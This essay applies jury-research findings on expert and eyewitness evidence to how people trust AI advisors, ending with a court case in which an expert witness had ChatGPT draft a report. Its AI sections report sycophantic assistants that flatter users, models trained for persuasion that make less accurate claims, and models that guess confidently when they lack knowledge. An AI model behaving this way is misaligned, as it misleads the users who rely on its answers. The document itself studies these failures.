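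In *Evidentiary instructions improve mock juror assessment of feature-comparison evidence*, Ribbers and Henneberg (2018) found a large effect. Their 174 participants read a case report with ear-print evidence, adapted from a 2002 English appeal. Those who also read an instruction about that evidence gave significantly less severe verdicts. People may know less about ear prints than about hair, which could make them more willing to change their minds, but neither experiment tested this.

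Less severe verdicts also don't show that people judged the evidence better, despite the paper's title. Neither this result nor the one on hair comparison shows whether a warning would reduce belief in good forensic evidence.

### New Jersey's instruction on eyewitnesses

Researchers have tested instructions about eyewitnesses much more thoroughly. American judges have used the *Telfaire* instruction since the 1970s to remind jurors to consider factors such as whether the witness had a good chance to see the offender. In an experiment by Greene that Papailiou and colleagues describe, it reduced guilty verdicts from 41% to 7% when the identification was strong. When the identification was weak, only 3% of mock jurors convicted with or without it. The instruction almost eliminated the distinction jurors had been making between strong and weak identifications.

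After the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on eyewitness evidence in *New Jersey v. Henderson* (2011), the state's courts introduced a much longer instruction to teach jurors more. The judge explains that memory doesn't work like a video recording and that a confident witness may still be wrong, then describes conditions that affect accuracy, including stress, distance, lighting, the presence of a weapon and the way police ran the lineup. Barry Scheck of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, predicted that the instructions would "revolutionize" how juries judge identifications.

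Papailiou and colleagues tested New Jersey's instruction with a filmed trial over the murder of a gas station cashier. In the strong version, the witness saw eight photographs, and the officer showing them did not know which one was the suspect. In the weak version, the witness saw five, and the officer knew who the suspect was and confirmed the witness's choice. With a standard instruction, 26% of mock jurors convicted on the strong identification and 23% on the weak one. With New Jersey's instruction, 12% and 9% did. The instruction lowered both conviction rates by 14 points, so it made jurors more skeptical but no better at telling a strong identification from a weak one.

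The evidence that convictions fell is stronger than the evidence that sensitivity did not change, because only about 59 of the 335 participants voted guilty. The odds ratio for the change in sensitivity, calculated from the paper's coefficients, is about 1.2, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.35 to 4.1. The experiment could have missed a large improvement or a large decline in people's ability to tell the identifications apart.

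Later experiments also found no gain in sensitivity from the original instruction, but they disagree about skepticism:

- Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Henderson Instructions*, showed a trial to 468 adults. The instruction made them more skeptical of the identification in general but did not change their verdicts.
- Jones, Bergold and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*, assigned 452 people to 20 versions of a filmed trial. No form of the instruction affected verdicts. Expert testimony about eyewitnesses lowered convictions whatever the quality of the identification.
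- Bergold, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom*, had 79 juries deliberate on an attempted rape case. The instruction changed neither individual verdicts nor the juries' verdicts.

The three tests are not fully independent, because many of the same researchers worked on all of them. The length of the instruction may partly explain why Papailiou and colleagues found a larger effect. The judge took about 15 minutes to read it in a video of about 35 minutes, whereas it would take up only 1% of a 25-hour trial.

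In *The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence in sensitizing jurors*, Skalon and Beaudry (2020) showed 232 participants videos of real eyewitnesses, some of whom had identified the wrong person. The researchers knew which witnesses were right, so they could check participants' judgments against the truth. When the identification procedure was fair, participants were more likely to believe accurate witnesses than mistaken ones, but suggestive procedures made them worse at telling who was right. Instructions from the Australian state of Victoria did not help, and after a suggestive procedure, participants who read them were more willing to believe the witness.

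In *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification*, Jones and Penrod (2018) found that a modified version of the instruction made people more sensitive to how well the witness could see the crime, while the original had no effect. *Eyewitness Identification Jury Instructions* reports a study in which mock jurors were most sensitive when they received the full instruction and evaluated the evidence before giving a verdict. This suggests that jurors may need a separate step for applying the judge's instructions.

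### Why jurors may not use a warning

In *Evaluating witness testimony*, Helm (2021) argues that judges usually give these instructions too late. By the end of the testimony, jurors may have already fitted the witness into their story of what happened. They can then use the instructions to support whatever they already believe. A juror who thinks the defendant is guilty can accept that confident witnesses are sometimes wrong and still decide that this one is right.

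Standard warnings are also abstract. If a judge says that confident people can be mistaken, without explaining why or giving an example, jurors learn of a risk but not how to recognize it. Papailiou and colleagues point out that New Jersey's instruction mentions "high levels of stress" without giving a threshold. A cautious juror might decide that any frightened witness is unreliable. But abstractness can't be the whole explanation, because some faults in their weak version were easy to check. For example, the judge said a lineup should include at least six people or photographs, and the witness had seen five.

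They suggest that jurors may instead have taken the long warning as a hint that the judge distrusted the witness. Jurors who thought so had no need to work through the details. Some jurors may barely notice an instruction. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* reports an experiment in which only 6.5% of participants mentioned the judge's warning about misinformation when they summarized the instructions. When the researchers asked directly, 25% said they did not remember it.

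Helm tested an instruction designed to avoid these problems. In the experiment, 411 British adults read a short murder case that depended on two eyewitnesses. In the weak version, one witness identified the defendant only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first. Before reading the evidence, some participants got a basic warning, others got a "training" instruction that explained how false memories form and gave examples from research, and the rest got neither.

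The training instruction reduced guilty verdicts in the weak case and left them almost unchanged in the strong one. The basic warning also came before the evidence but did not significantly change verdicts, so warning jurors early doesn't seem to be enough.

Papailiou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Pawlenko and colleagues in which 293 students read a murder case. Some first saw a 24-slide tutorial on judging eyewitnesses. The tutorial lowered convictions when the identification was weak and raised them when it was strong. The table compares guilty verdicts in the four experiments. Its last column shows how much the gap in guilty verdicts between strong and weak evidence widened or narrowed.

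| Guidance | Weak evidence: without → with guidance | Strong evidence: without → with guidance | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Telfaire* instruction | 3% → 3% | 41% → 7% | −34 points |
| New Jersey instruction | 23% → 9% | 26% → 12% | 0 |
| Slide tutorial | about 30% → 16% | about 30% → 55% | about +39 |
| Helm's training instruction | 41% → 24% | 72% → 73% | +19 |

Helm's result is promising but tentative. The interaction, which tests whether the instruction's effect differed between weak and strong evidence, just missed statistical significance (p = .096). The instruction also covered memories that change after the event, which was the specific problem in the weak case, so a judge would have to know which problem to explain.

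### From eyewitnesses to experts

Jurors judging an expert also have to apply general advice to particular testimony. The eyewitness research therefore gives some reason to expect that a general warning about experts would either have little effect or lower belief in good and bad experts alike. We can't predict from it which would happen, or how large the effect would be.

Jurors may find the advice harder to apply to experts. They can count photographs, but McAuliff and Duckworth's mock jurors could remember a flaw in a study without seeing why it mattered. On the other hand, a clear explanation might change jurors' minds more easily about hair comparison than about memory, because few people have firm beliefs about hair comparison, while everyone has beliefs about memory from their own life.

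Papailiou and colleagues suggest letting judges leave out warnings that don't apply, so that jurors hear about lineup problems only when the police made mistakes. The same approach would suit expert evidence only if judges can find its flaws, and Kovera and McAuliff's study of judges gives reason to doubt that they can.

### Tutorials

Jurors can learn the background to a dispute from a tutorial without being told which expert to doubt. In patent cases, the parties often give the judge one. Hans describes a video on the patent process that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, made for jurors. In a small study, it greatly increased their knowledge. But some patent lawyers objected that it favored the patent office's point of view, and courts don't seem to use it routinely. As with a neutral expert, jurors may trust a tutorial without noticing what it leaves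 out.

Learning more about a method can also change how much people trust it. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) tested DNA tutorials and compared spoken expert testimony with a multimedia version. Mock jurors trusted DNA evidence less after hearing the expert, though they trusted it more if they considered the expert neutral. Lower trust could be an improvement if people start out thinking DNA evidence can't be wrong.

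Researchers have also tried teaching jurors to recognize specific language. In 2018 the US Justice Department approved guidelines telling forensic experts not to use terms such as "error free" or "to a scientific certainty". Criminal Legal News describes a four-minute training video that uses these guidelines to help jurors distinguish good forensic testimony from bad. *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* reports that the video can help them evaluate testimony. Jurors can easily listen for a forbidden phrase, whereas most warnings are vague. But an examiner could avoid the phrase and still use an untested method.

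### Notes, questions and checklists

In 1993 the Arizona judge B. Michael Dann proposed running trials more like classes, with jurors taking notes, asking questions and learning the relevant law at the start. He later tested some of these ideas with Hans and the law professor David Kaye. For *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (2005), they showed a robbery trial to 480 people who had come for jury duty in Delaware. These mock jurors then deliberated in 60 juries of eight.

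The main evidence was mitochondrial DNA from two hairs in a sweatshirt that police found near the bank. This DNA passes only from mother to child, so everyone in the same maternal line shares it. Experts for both sides agreed that the hairs matched the defendant but disagreed about how common the match was. The prosecution's expert estimated that 6 men in the area could have left the hairs, while the defense's expert estimated 57.

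The researchers gave ten juries no aids and divided the rest among five conditions, all of which allowed notes. Some conditions added the chance to ask questions, a checklist, a notebook or all three. The notebook contained the experts' slides, a glossary and the checklist. The checklist took jurors through the evidence in order, starting with whether the sweatshirt was the robber's. They then decided whether the laboratory had read the DNA correctly, whether the samples matched, which expert's estimate was right and how likely it was that the hairs came from the defendant. According to the checklist, a "no" at certain steps meant that the DNA analysis would not help them identify the robber.

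Juries given aids showed no significant benefit when compared directly with juries that had none, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005). In other comparisons, made after deliberation, jurors with notebooks scored better on factual questions than the combined group of jurors without them, and jurors with checklists did better on a broader test. Jurors who used their checklist or notebook also outscored those who had one but ignored it, though more careful jurors may have been more likely to use it.

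Letting jurors take notes and ask questions did not improve their understanding. Only 22% of the jurors who could ask questions did so, although real jurors in the Arizona project asked hundreds. Hans suggests that these measures did not help because the trial lasted only an hour and had only two experts. Notes could be more useful when jurors must remember testimony from weeks earlier.

Most jurors learned the basic science. Ninety percent understood that mitochondrial DNA comes only from the mother, so they saw that the defendant's half-brother on his father's side could not explain the match. But some accepted a serious error by the prosecutor, who argued that because the test excluded 99.98% of white men, there was only a 0.02% chance that the defendant was innocent. If six men could have left the hairs and nothing else distinguished them, the chance that the hairs came from the defendant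 would be one in six, or about 17%. Other evidence might raise that figure a great deal, but the DNA alone could not raise it to 99.98%.

These tests measured how well jurors understood the evidence. The researchers did not compare a sound DNA analysis with a flawed one, so they couldn't test whether the aids made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the analysis. The checklist included a question about which expert had calculated correctly, but no explanation of how to decide.

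Deliberation generally improved understanding, especially among jurors with less formal education, who had the most room to improve. In *Science in the jury box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2011) found that jurors who had taken more science and mathematics courses understood the evidence better. Hans warns against using such differences to justify special juries of educated people for complex cases, as some lawyers and scholars would. One reason is that educated people can be especially good at interpreting science to support the outcome they prefer.

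## Experiments on people who take advice from AI

Jurors at least hear a judge tell them how to weigh an expert's opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together usually gets an answer in smooth prose and, at most, a line warning that AI can make mistakes. If people treat AI advisors much as jurors treat experts, the jury research supports four predictions:

- Sure wording will raise trust whether or not the advice is right.
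- Surface features such as length and polish will matter most when users can't judge the content.
- Users will correct for overconfidence only when they see the advisor's errors.
- Users will find it hard to notice when an advisor leans toward its client.

Few experiments on AI advice were designed to test these predictions, and the older ones used AI models much weaker than today's. A better model gives fewer wrong answers, but people still have to decide whether to believe an answer they can't check.

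### Sure wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 American adults answers from three AI models. Each person read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. These models also calculate a probability for each possible answer, which users don't normally see. The researchers compared these probabilities with people's estimates.

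They then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Model's internal probability | People who read the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but little of it reached the readers.

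People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions that spread the models' internal probabilities evenly, which lowered accuracy to 55% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for PaLM2. Anyone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have been too optimistic. But the choice of questions can't explain why people could barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

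In the second part of the study, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, each step up in stated certainty made people more confident in the answer. The researchers had spread the three wordings evenly across the questions, so the wording was unrelated to accuracy. People followed it anyway, an example of the confidence heuristic operating on text alone.

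The surest wording also did best. The most confident delivery did not do best in Cramer and his colleagues' films, but their psychologist said "always" and "all", which are stronger than "I am sure".

Relying on the wording makes sense if it tracks accuracy. When Steyvers and his colleagues analyzed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. They had a better idea of when to doubt the model but still didn't know the right answer, like a juror who learns that a toxicologist is unsure.

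Hedging is less useful when it doesn't track accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers made users less confident and less willing to accept advice, but no more accurate, a result that jury researchers would call skepticism without sensitivity.

### Length, polish and citations

Steyvers and his colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The barest versions gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with the barest versions (57%).

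These participants could rarely judge the content. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that length sways people who can't judge an answer, but it doesn't show that length sways them more than it sways people who can.

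*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend, so they could compare how successfully it argued for true and false answers.

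True answers were more persuasive than false ones only when students had been very confident in their original answer. When the assistant gave a one-line hint instead of holding a conversation, true answers had no advantage. In the first of the four experiments, an assistant that had been right in four earlier conversations and then defended a false answer moved students' confidence toward it by an average of 46 points. The average for true and false answers together was 45.

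This suggests that content matters more when people have something to check it against. But confidence is only a rough measure of knowledge. In a pilot group, students were 64% confident on average but got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. Students with a high need for cognition resisted the assistant best, as the theory predicts, which is a clearer sign of peripheral processing. In Price and Stone's study, however, such students especially liked an overconfident financial advisor.

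Medical questions are a natural test because most patients can't check the answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from a health website and had an AI model write its own replies. Four physicians graded the AI replies, of which 56% fell into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group. Across three experiments, a total of 300 people each saw 10 replies written by doctors or the AI.

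When they didn't know the source, people rated accurate AI replies as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' replies. They rated inaccurate AI replies about the same as the doctors', and were just as ready to follow the harmful advice in some of them. Accuracy may therefore have made some difference to the ratings. The "low-accuracy" label covered replies that most of the physicians had marked "maybe" as well as clear mistakes.

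The researchers found no significant difference between the replies in word count, tone or readability scores, so length or simplicity does not readily explain this. But people rated the AI replies easier to understand, at 4.53 out of 5 for the accurate ones and 4.56 for the inaccurate ones, compared with 4.32 for the doctors' replies. Some of the doctors had written in clipped sentences with typing errors, so smooth prose may have helped the AI much as fluent speech helped witnesses in the Durham experiments.

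People also trusted the accurate AI replies more when the researchers told them that a doctor had written them. Without a label, people identified the source correctly between 50% and 53% of the time, which is about chance, though they felt fairly sure of their guesses.

An experiment on legal advice had a similar result. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on advice from an AI model than on advice from lawyers. In another experiment in the paper, people identified the source more often than chance, though far from perfectly. The researchers didn't match the two kinds of advice for length or complexity, so either could explain the preference. The preference is a mistake only if the AI's advice was worse than the lawyers'.

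Explanations and citations look like content, but they can also work as cues. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers had citations. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when the sources only weakly supported the answer. Citations probably help readers who open them but mislead those who only notice that they are there.

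People don't accept everything an AI advisor suggests. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. The AI was usually right, so there was more correct advice to reject, and these figures don't show that participants did worse than they would have by rejecting advice at random.

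The paper's other figures allow a correction for this. If the four groups were of similar size, participants accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice in about 64% of trials. Subtracting the 9.7% in which they rejected wrong advice leaves about 54% in which they accepted correct advice. Adding the 20.8% in which they rejected correct advice means the AI was right about 75% of the time. Participants therefore rejected about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much. Adding explanations and more detailed advice changed how often participants followed the AI without improving that ability.

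### When users see the errors

In the weight-guessing experiments by Sah and colleagues, people stopped favoring confident advisors once they saw, for free, how often those advisors were wrong. Jones and colleagues tested whether the same happens with AI assistants. In the first four conversations, the assistant always defended the right answer, always defended the wrong one, or was right half the time. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded students in the fifth conversation. The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, while students in the second never saw it.

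| Students persuaded by the assistant | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| They saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| They did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students trusted an assistant that had been wrong every time about as much as one that had been right every time. The difference between 38% and 48% was not reliable. Students trusted the misleading assistant this much even though, on two of the early questions, it had argued against correct answers they had given with high confidence.

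Feedback worked mainly by lowering trust. Students relied heavily on the assistant from the start and cut back only after they saw it fail. They found it harder to adjust to an assistant that was right half the time. Its influence on the last answer did not differ reliably from that of an assistant that had always been wrong.

Most AI systems people use are right far more than half the time on ordinary questions, which makes their errors harder to learn from. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a user has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of seeing no error in five conversations, even if the user always finds out whether the answer was right.

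With more practice, people can learn to correct for a particular kind of overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people played 50 rounds of an online game. In each round, they watched colored dots for one second, then saw an AI's prediction of which color had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each color had the same number of dots, so they could do well only by working out what the confidence figures meant.

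The AI was right half the time in every version. The well-calibrated AI typically reported about 73% confidence when right and 27% when wrong, while the overconfident one reported about 88% when right and 50% when wrong. A third version was more confident when wrong than when right.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds → last 10 | Wrong predictions accepted, first 10 → last 10 |
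|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 62% → 86% | 48% → 18% |
| Overconfident | 55% → 87% | 62% → 19% |
| Reversed | 42% → 69% | 68% → 35% |

People who played with the overconfident AI at first accepted most of its wrong predictions, but they ended about as accurate as those whose AI was well calibrated. People with an underconfident AI also learned well. But 44% of those with the reversed version never learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

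This is good evidence that people can adjust, but the game was unusually easy to learn from. Players got 50 corrections in about nine minutes, and the confidence figures separated right predictions from wrong ones so sharply that a perfect player could have been right 97% of the time. A chatbot that writes just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right gives its users nothing comparable to learn from. Feedback can also distract people from better information. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes evidence that people may pay more attention to an AI's past performance than to its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate.

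How often users notice an AI system's errors depends on what they ask. A programmer finds out within seconds that a piece of code doesn't run. Someone who gets bad advice about a lease may find out two years later, when it leads to a loss, or may never connect the loss with the advice.

### An advisor that agrees with its user

Experts hired by opposing sides score the same offender differently, and they are poor at spotting which of their colleagues do this. An AI advisor's client is usually the user, so an advisor that leans toward its client is sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In court, one person pays the expert and another judges the testimony, but the user of an AI advisor does both and has less reason to be suspicious of a pleasant answer.

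*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment on advice about personal conflicts. Compared with less agreeable replies, sycophantic ones made people more convinced they were in the right (by 2.1 points on the researchers' rating scale) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 1.4 points). People also rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the assistant more, both to perform well and on moral questions, and were more willing to use it again.

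Those results are for an assistant without a humanlike style. When the assistant had a humanlike style, sycophancy increased moral trust by only about 0.01 points (0.545 − 0.538), and the gain in willingness to return fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. Sycophancy still made people about 2 points more convinced that they were in the right.

The ratings don't show whether people noticed the bias. Some may have recognized the flattery and enjoyed it. But people who notice that a hired expert is biased normally trust the expert less, and there was no sign of that here. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found in their transcripts that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with persuading a student. This is only a correlation, and advisors may have flattered students who were already starting to agree.

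An AI advisor can also work for someone other than its user, such as a political campaign. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models try to change people's minds on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 participants. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked by getting the models to put more information in their messages. Where the methods made models more persuasive, they also made the claims less accurate.

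The models gained influence as they became less accurate, which suggests that people either didn't notice the drop in accuracy or didn't hold it against the AI. The experiments don't establish that the false claims persuaded people, since the number of facts alone could have worked as a cue, as a long explanation can. Political opinions may also be a poor guide to how people treat a medical answer. Still, these experiments provide much more evidence than any jury experiment has, and they involve the kind of advisor that courts worry about most, one that is knowledgeable, fluent and working for one side.

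The evidence that people overlook an advisor's bias is therefore suggestive but indirect. To test this directly, researchers would need to ask people whether an AI advisor was favoring them or a third party, and compare their answers with which one it actually favored.

### How often AI models guess

The danger of trusting smooth answers depends on how often a model gives one when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with factual questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. The test calculates the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none. The company calls this the "hallucination rate", but it is easier to understand as a guessing rate.

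The rates differ widely between leading models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

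A guessing rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Combining the two figures shows roughly what happened on every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong |
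|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly of the three, but its definite answers were about three times as likely to be wrong as Gemini 4 Carbon's. Argon's answers were the safest to believe, but it gave no full answer to half of the questions, which some users would find unhelpful. The company has removed the questions that had become too easy for current models, so everyday questions should produce fewer errors than these.

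The guessing rate is related to calibration but differs from it, because it counts a wrong answer that begins "I think" the same as one that sounds certain. A model with a high guessing rate could still have well-calibrated wording, which would alert users that an answer might be wrong.

These rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra scored 50%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 59% within a few weeks. People in Li and Steyvers' game needed dozens of rounds to learn one AI's habits. A user who learns when to doubt a chatbot may have to start again after the next update, without knowing that anything has changed.

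### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI advisor that communicates in text has no face, posture or voice. Users lose little by this, since demeanor is a poor guide to honesty. It can even help, because users won't dismiss correct advice over signs of nervousness. But a human expert who reaches the limit of their knowledge may hesitate, and the hesitation can be informative. An AI model can write equally polished prose whether or not it has reached that limit.

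An AI model has no degrees, fee or history of testifying for one side. Jurors rely heavily on experience, which predicts accuracy poorly, so the absence of these cues is a modest improvement. More importantly, researchers can put thousands of questions to an AI model and count its errors, while jurors rarely have such a record for an expert witness. But few users look up test results before asking a question, and an average over thousands of questions doesn't show whether a particular answer is right.

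An expert can also lose a license or a reputation, or face prosecution for lying under oath. An AI system can't, though the company behind it can lose customers and lawsuits. How much those risks restrain the company depends on whether customers can recognize bad advice. The sycophancy experiment suggests that they may prefer bad advice and return for it, which gives the company a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

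The effect of scale is harder to judge. Suppose 1,000 patients put the same question to 1,000 doctors, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. About 100 patients get a wrong answer, and if a few patients compare answers, they will probably discover that the doctors disagree. If all 1,000 ask one AI model with a 10% chance of being wrong on that question, nearly all of them may get the right answer or nearly all the wrong one. The average number of mistakes is the same, but patients who compare answers will find that the answers agree. In practice the agreement would be less complete, because a model's answers vary with how people phrase a question. But the developer can correct the mistake for everyone at once, while courts cannot correct a mistaken belief held by 1,000 experts.

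Developers can also set the tone of every answer an AI advisor gives, while a trial consultant can coach one expert to sound moderately confident. Used well, this control is the greatest advantage that AI advisors have over witnesses. A developer could train a model to sound sure only when it is likely to be right, and Steyvers and his colleagues' results suggest that users would respond sensibly. But Hackenburg and colleagues showed that developers can also train a model to be more persuasive and make it less accurate. Artificial Analysis now has a separate test of how models communicate, covering 30 personality traits, so outsiders can at least monitor style.

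The lack of an opponent is probably the most damaging difference. In the PCB trial by Salerno and colleagues, a lawyer pointed out the weaker study's flaws, and students could then discuss them with one another. Someone alone with a chatbot has neither kind of help, and no judge decides which AI answers are reliable enough to hear. The closest equivalent to a judge's instruction is a printed warning. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about health information lowered trust in AI but didn't change how confident people felt about their decisions to rely on it.

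AI users have an advantage over most jurors because they can ask as many questions as they like and get immediate answers. The Arizona jurors also asked questions, but on a smaller scale. Users can ask an AI advisor what its answer is based on, what evidence would count against it and what a critic would say. But conversation also gives the advisor more chances to persuade. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI assistants changed more minds in conversation than with one-line hints. When students could talk to either an AI assistant or another person, the AI persuaded them 83% of the time and the person 65%.

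The human advisors in that comparison were other participants, not experts, so the gap might close against a professional. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive on social and political issues than competitive debaters, including four world champions. A user who tries to cross-examine an AI advisor is usually less practiced at arguing than the AI, unlike a lawyer, who is usually more practiced than the witness.

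## AI-written expert evidence in court

AI-written advice also reaches courts, sometimes through human experts who use a chatbot to prepare their reports. In court, unlike in a private chat, opposing lawyers have a strong motive to find out where an opinion came from. Most of what we know so far comes from individual cases and debates over new rules. We can sometimes learn from a case how an expert used AI, but not whether the same jury would have decided differently if the expert hadn't used it.

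### The Watson Grinding explosion

Early on January 24, 2020, an employee at Watson Grinding and Manufacturing in Houston switched on a light and the building exploded. About 600 gallons of propylene, a flammable gas, had leaked overnight, according to The Texas Lawbook. The blast killed two employees and a nearby resident. Residents and business owners sued 3M, arguing that it had failed to service the plant's gas detection system properly, while 3M blamed Watson Grinding.

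3M hired Josh Autenrieth, a mechanical engineer, to write an independent report. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) puts his fee at $475 an hour and $90,000 in total, or about 190 hours for a 30-page report. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. Autenrieth's deposition, the questioning under oath before trial, stopped for three hours so that he could collect his ChatGPT logs, which came to 350 pages.

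*Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Autenrieth's prompts to ChatGPT from court records. He asked for "an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M" and wanted it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". According to Irish Legal News' *US*, he also wanted it to explain why his background suited him to give this opinion. He uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" Large parts of the finished report were identical to ChatGPT's first version.

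3M then tried to disqualify its own expert. The plaintiffs called him to the stand instead, and he told the jury about the prompts he had typed. He admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of the report but defended his credentials. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded the plaintiffs $61.5 million. 3M still denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

### Four juries, one explosion

Three other juries had already reached very different verdicts about the same explosion before the trial covered in CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, so the prompts may not be why 3M lost. *Jury awards $38 million to 5 victims* (Jones, 2025) and *Jury awarded $118 million in damages to 7 victims* (Jones, 2025) reported the first two verdicts, and *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* (Casady, 2026) reported the third. The 49% figure below comes from an EZ Newswire press release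 that quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers.

| Trial | Plaintiffs | 3M's share of the fault | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Five residents | not reported | $37.9 million |
| November 2025 | Seven victims | 49% | $118 million |
| May 2026 | Six business owners | none | none from 3M |
| Trial with the ChatGPT prompts | Not reported | 30% | $61.5 million |

The jury that heard about the prompts blamed 3M more than the May jury did and less than the November jury did. The plaintiffs differed from trial to trial, and the evidence probably did too, so these verdicts can't show whether the prompts hurt 3M badly.

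The May verdict also shows that a bad report can have a defensible conclusion. After a trial of more than three weeks, the jurors unanimously decided that 3M was not at fault, which is what Autenrieth had asked ChatGPT to argue. His prompts are a good reason to ignore his report, but they are not evidence of whether 3M serviced the gas detectors properly, so a juror would be wrong to treat them as proof that 3M was at fault.

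### What prompts reveal

Jurors normally see an expert's finished opinion and very little of how the expert reached it. In federal civil cases, the rules protect an expert's drafts and most of the expert's exchanges with the lawyers from disclosure. Murrie and his colleagues showed that experts as a group drift toward the side that hires them, but did not identify which individuals had drifted. The Point's *AI prompts in discovery* (2026) observes that suspicions about commissioned reports usually cannot be proved.

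Prompts can provide that proof for a single expert. Autenrieth's prompts show that he asked for a conclusion, and lawyers can use the logs to compare his report with ChatGPT's text. His question about the equipment suggests that he didn't know something that a gas detection expert should. He also asked the chatbot to present his credentials, one of the cues that jurors rely on. A human assistant might have objected to some of these requests, but a sycophantic chatbot is likely to comply, adding its bias to the expert's.

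Still, prompts don't fully show how an expert reached an opinion. An expert could inspect the equipment, form an honest opinion and then ask a chatbot to argue for it as strongly as possible. Lawyers with 350 pages to choose from will also read out the most embarrassing lines. Jurors may then react to a crude phrase as they do to a nervous voice, without considering whether the engineering is right.

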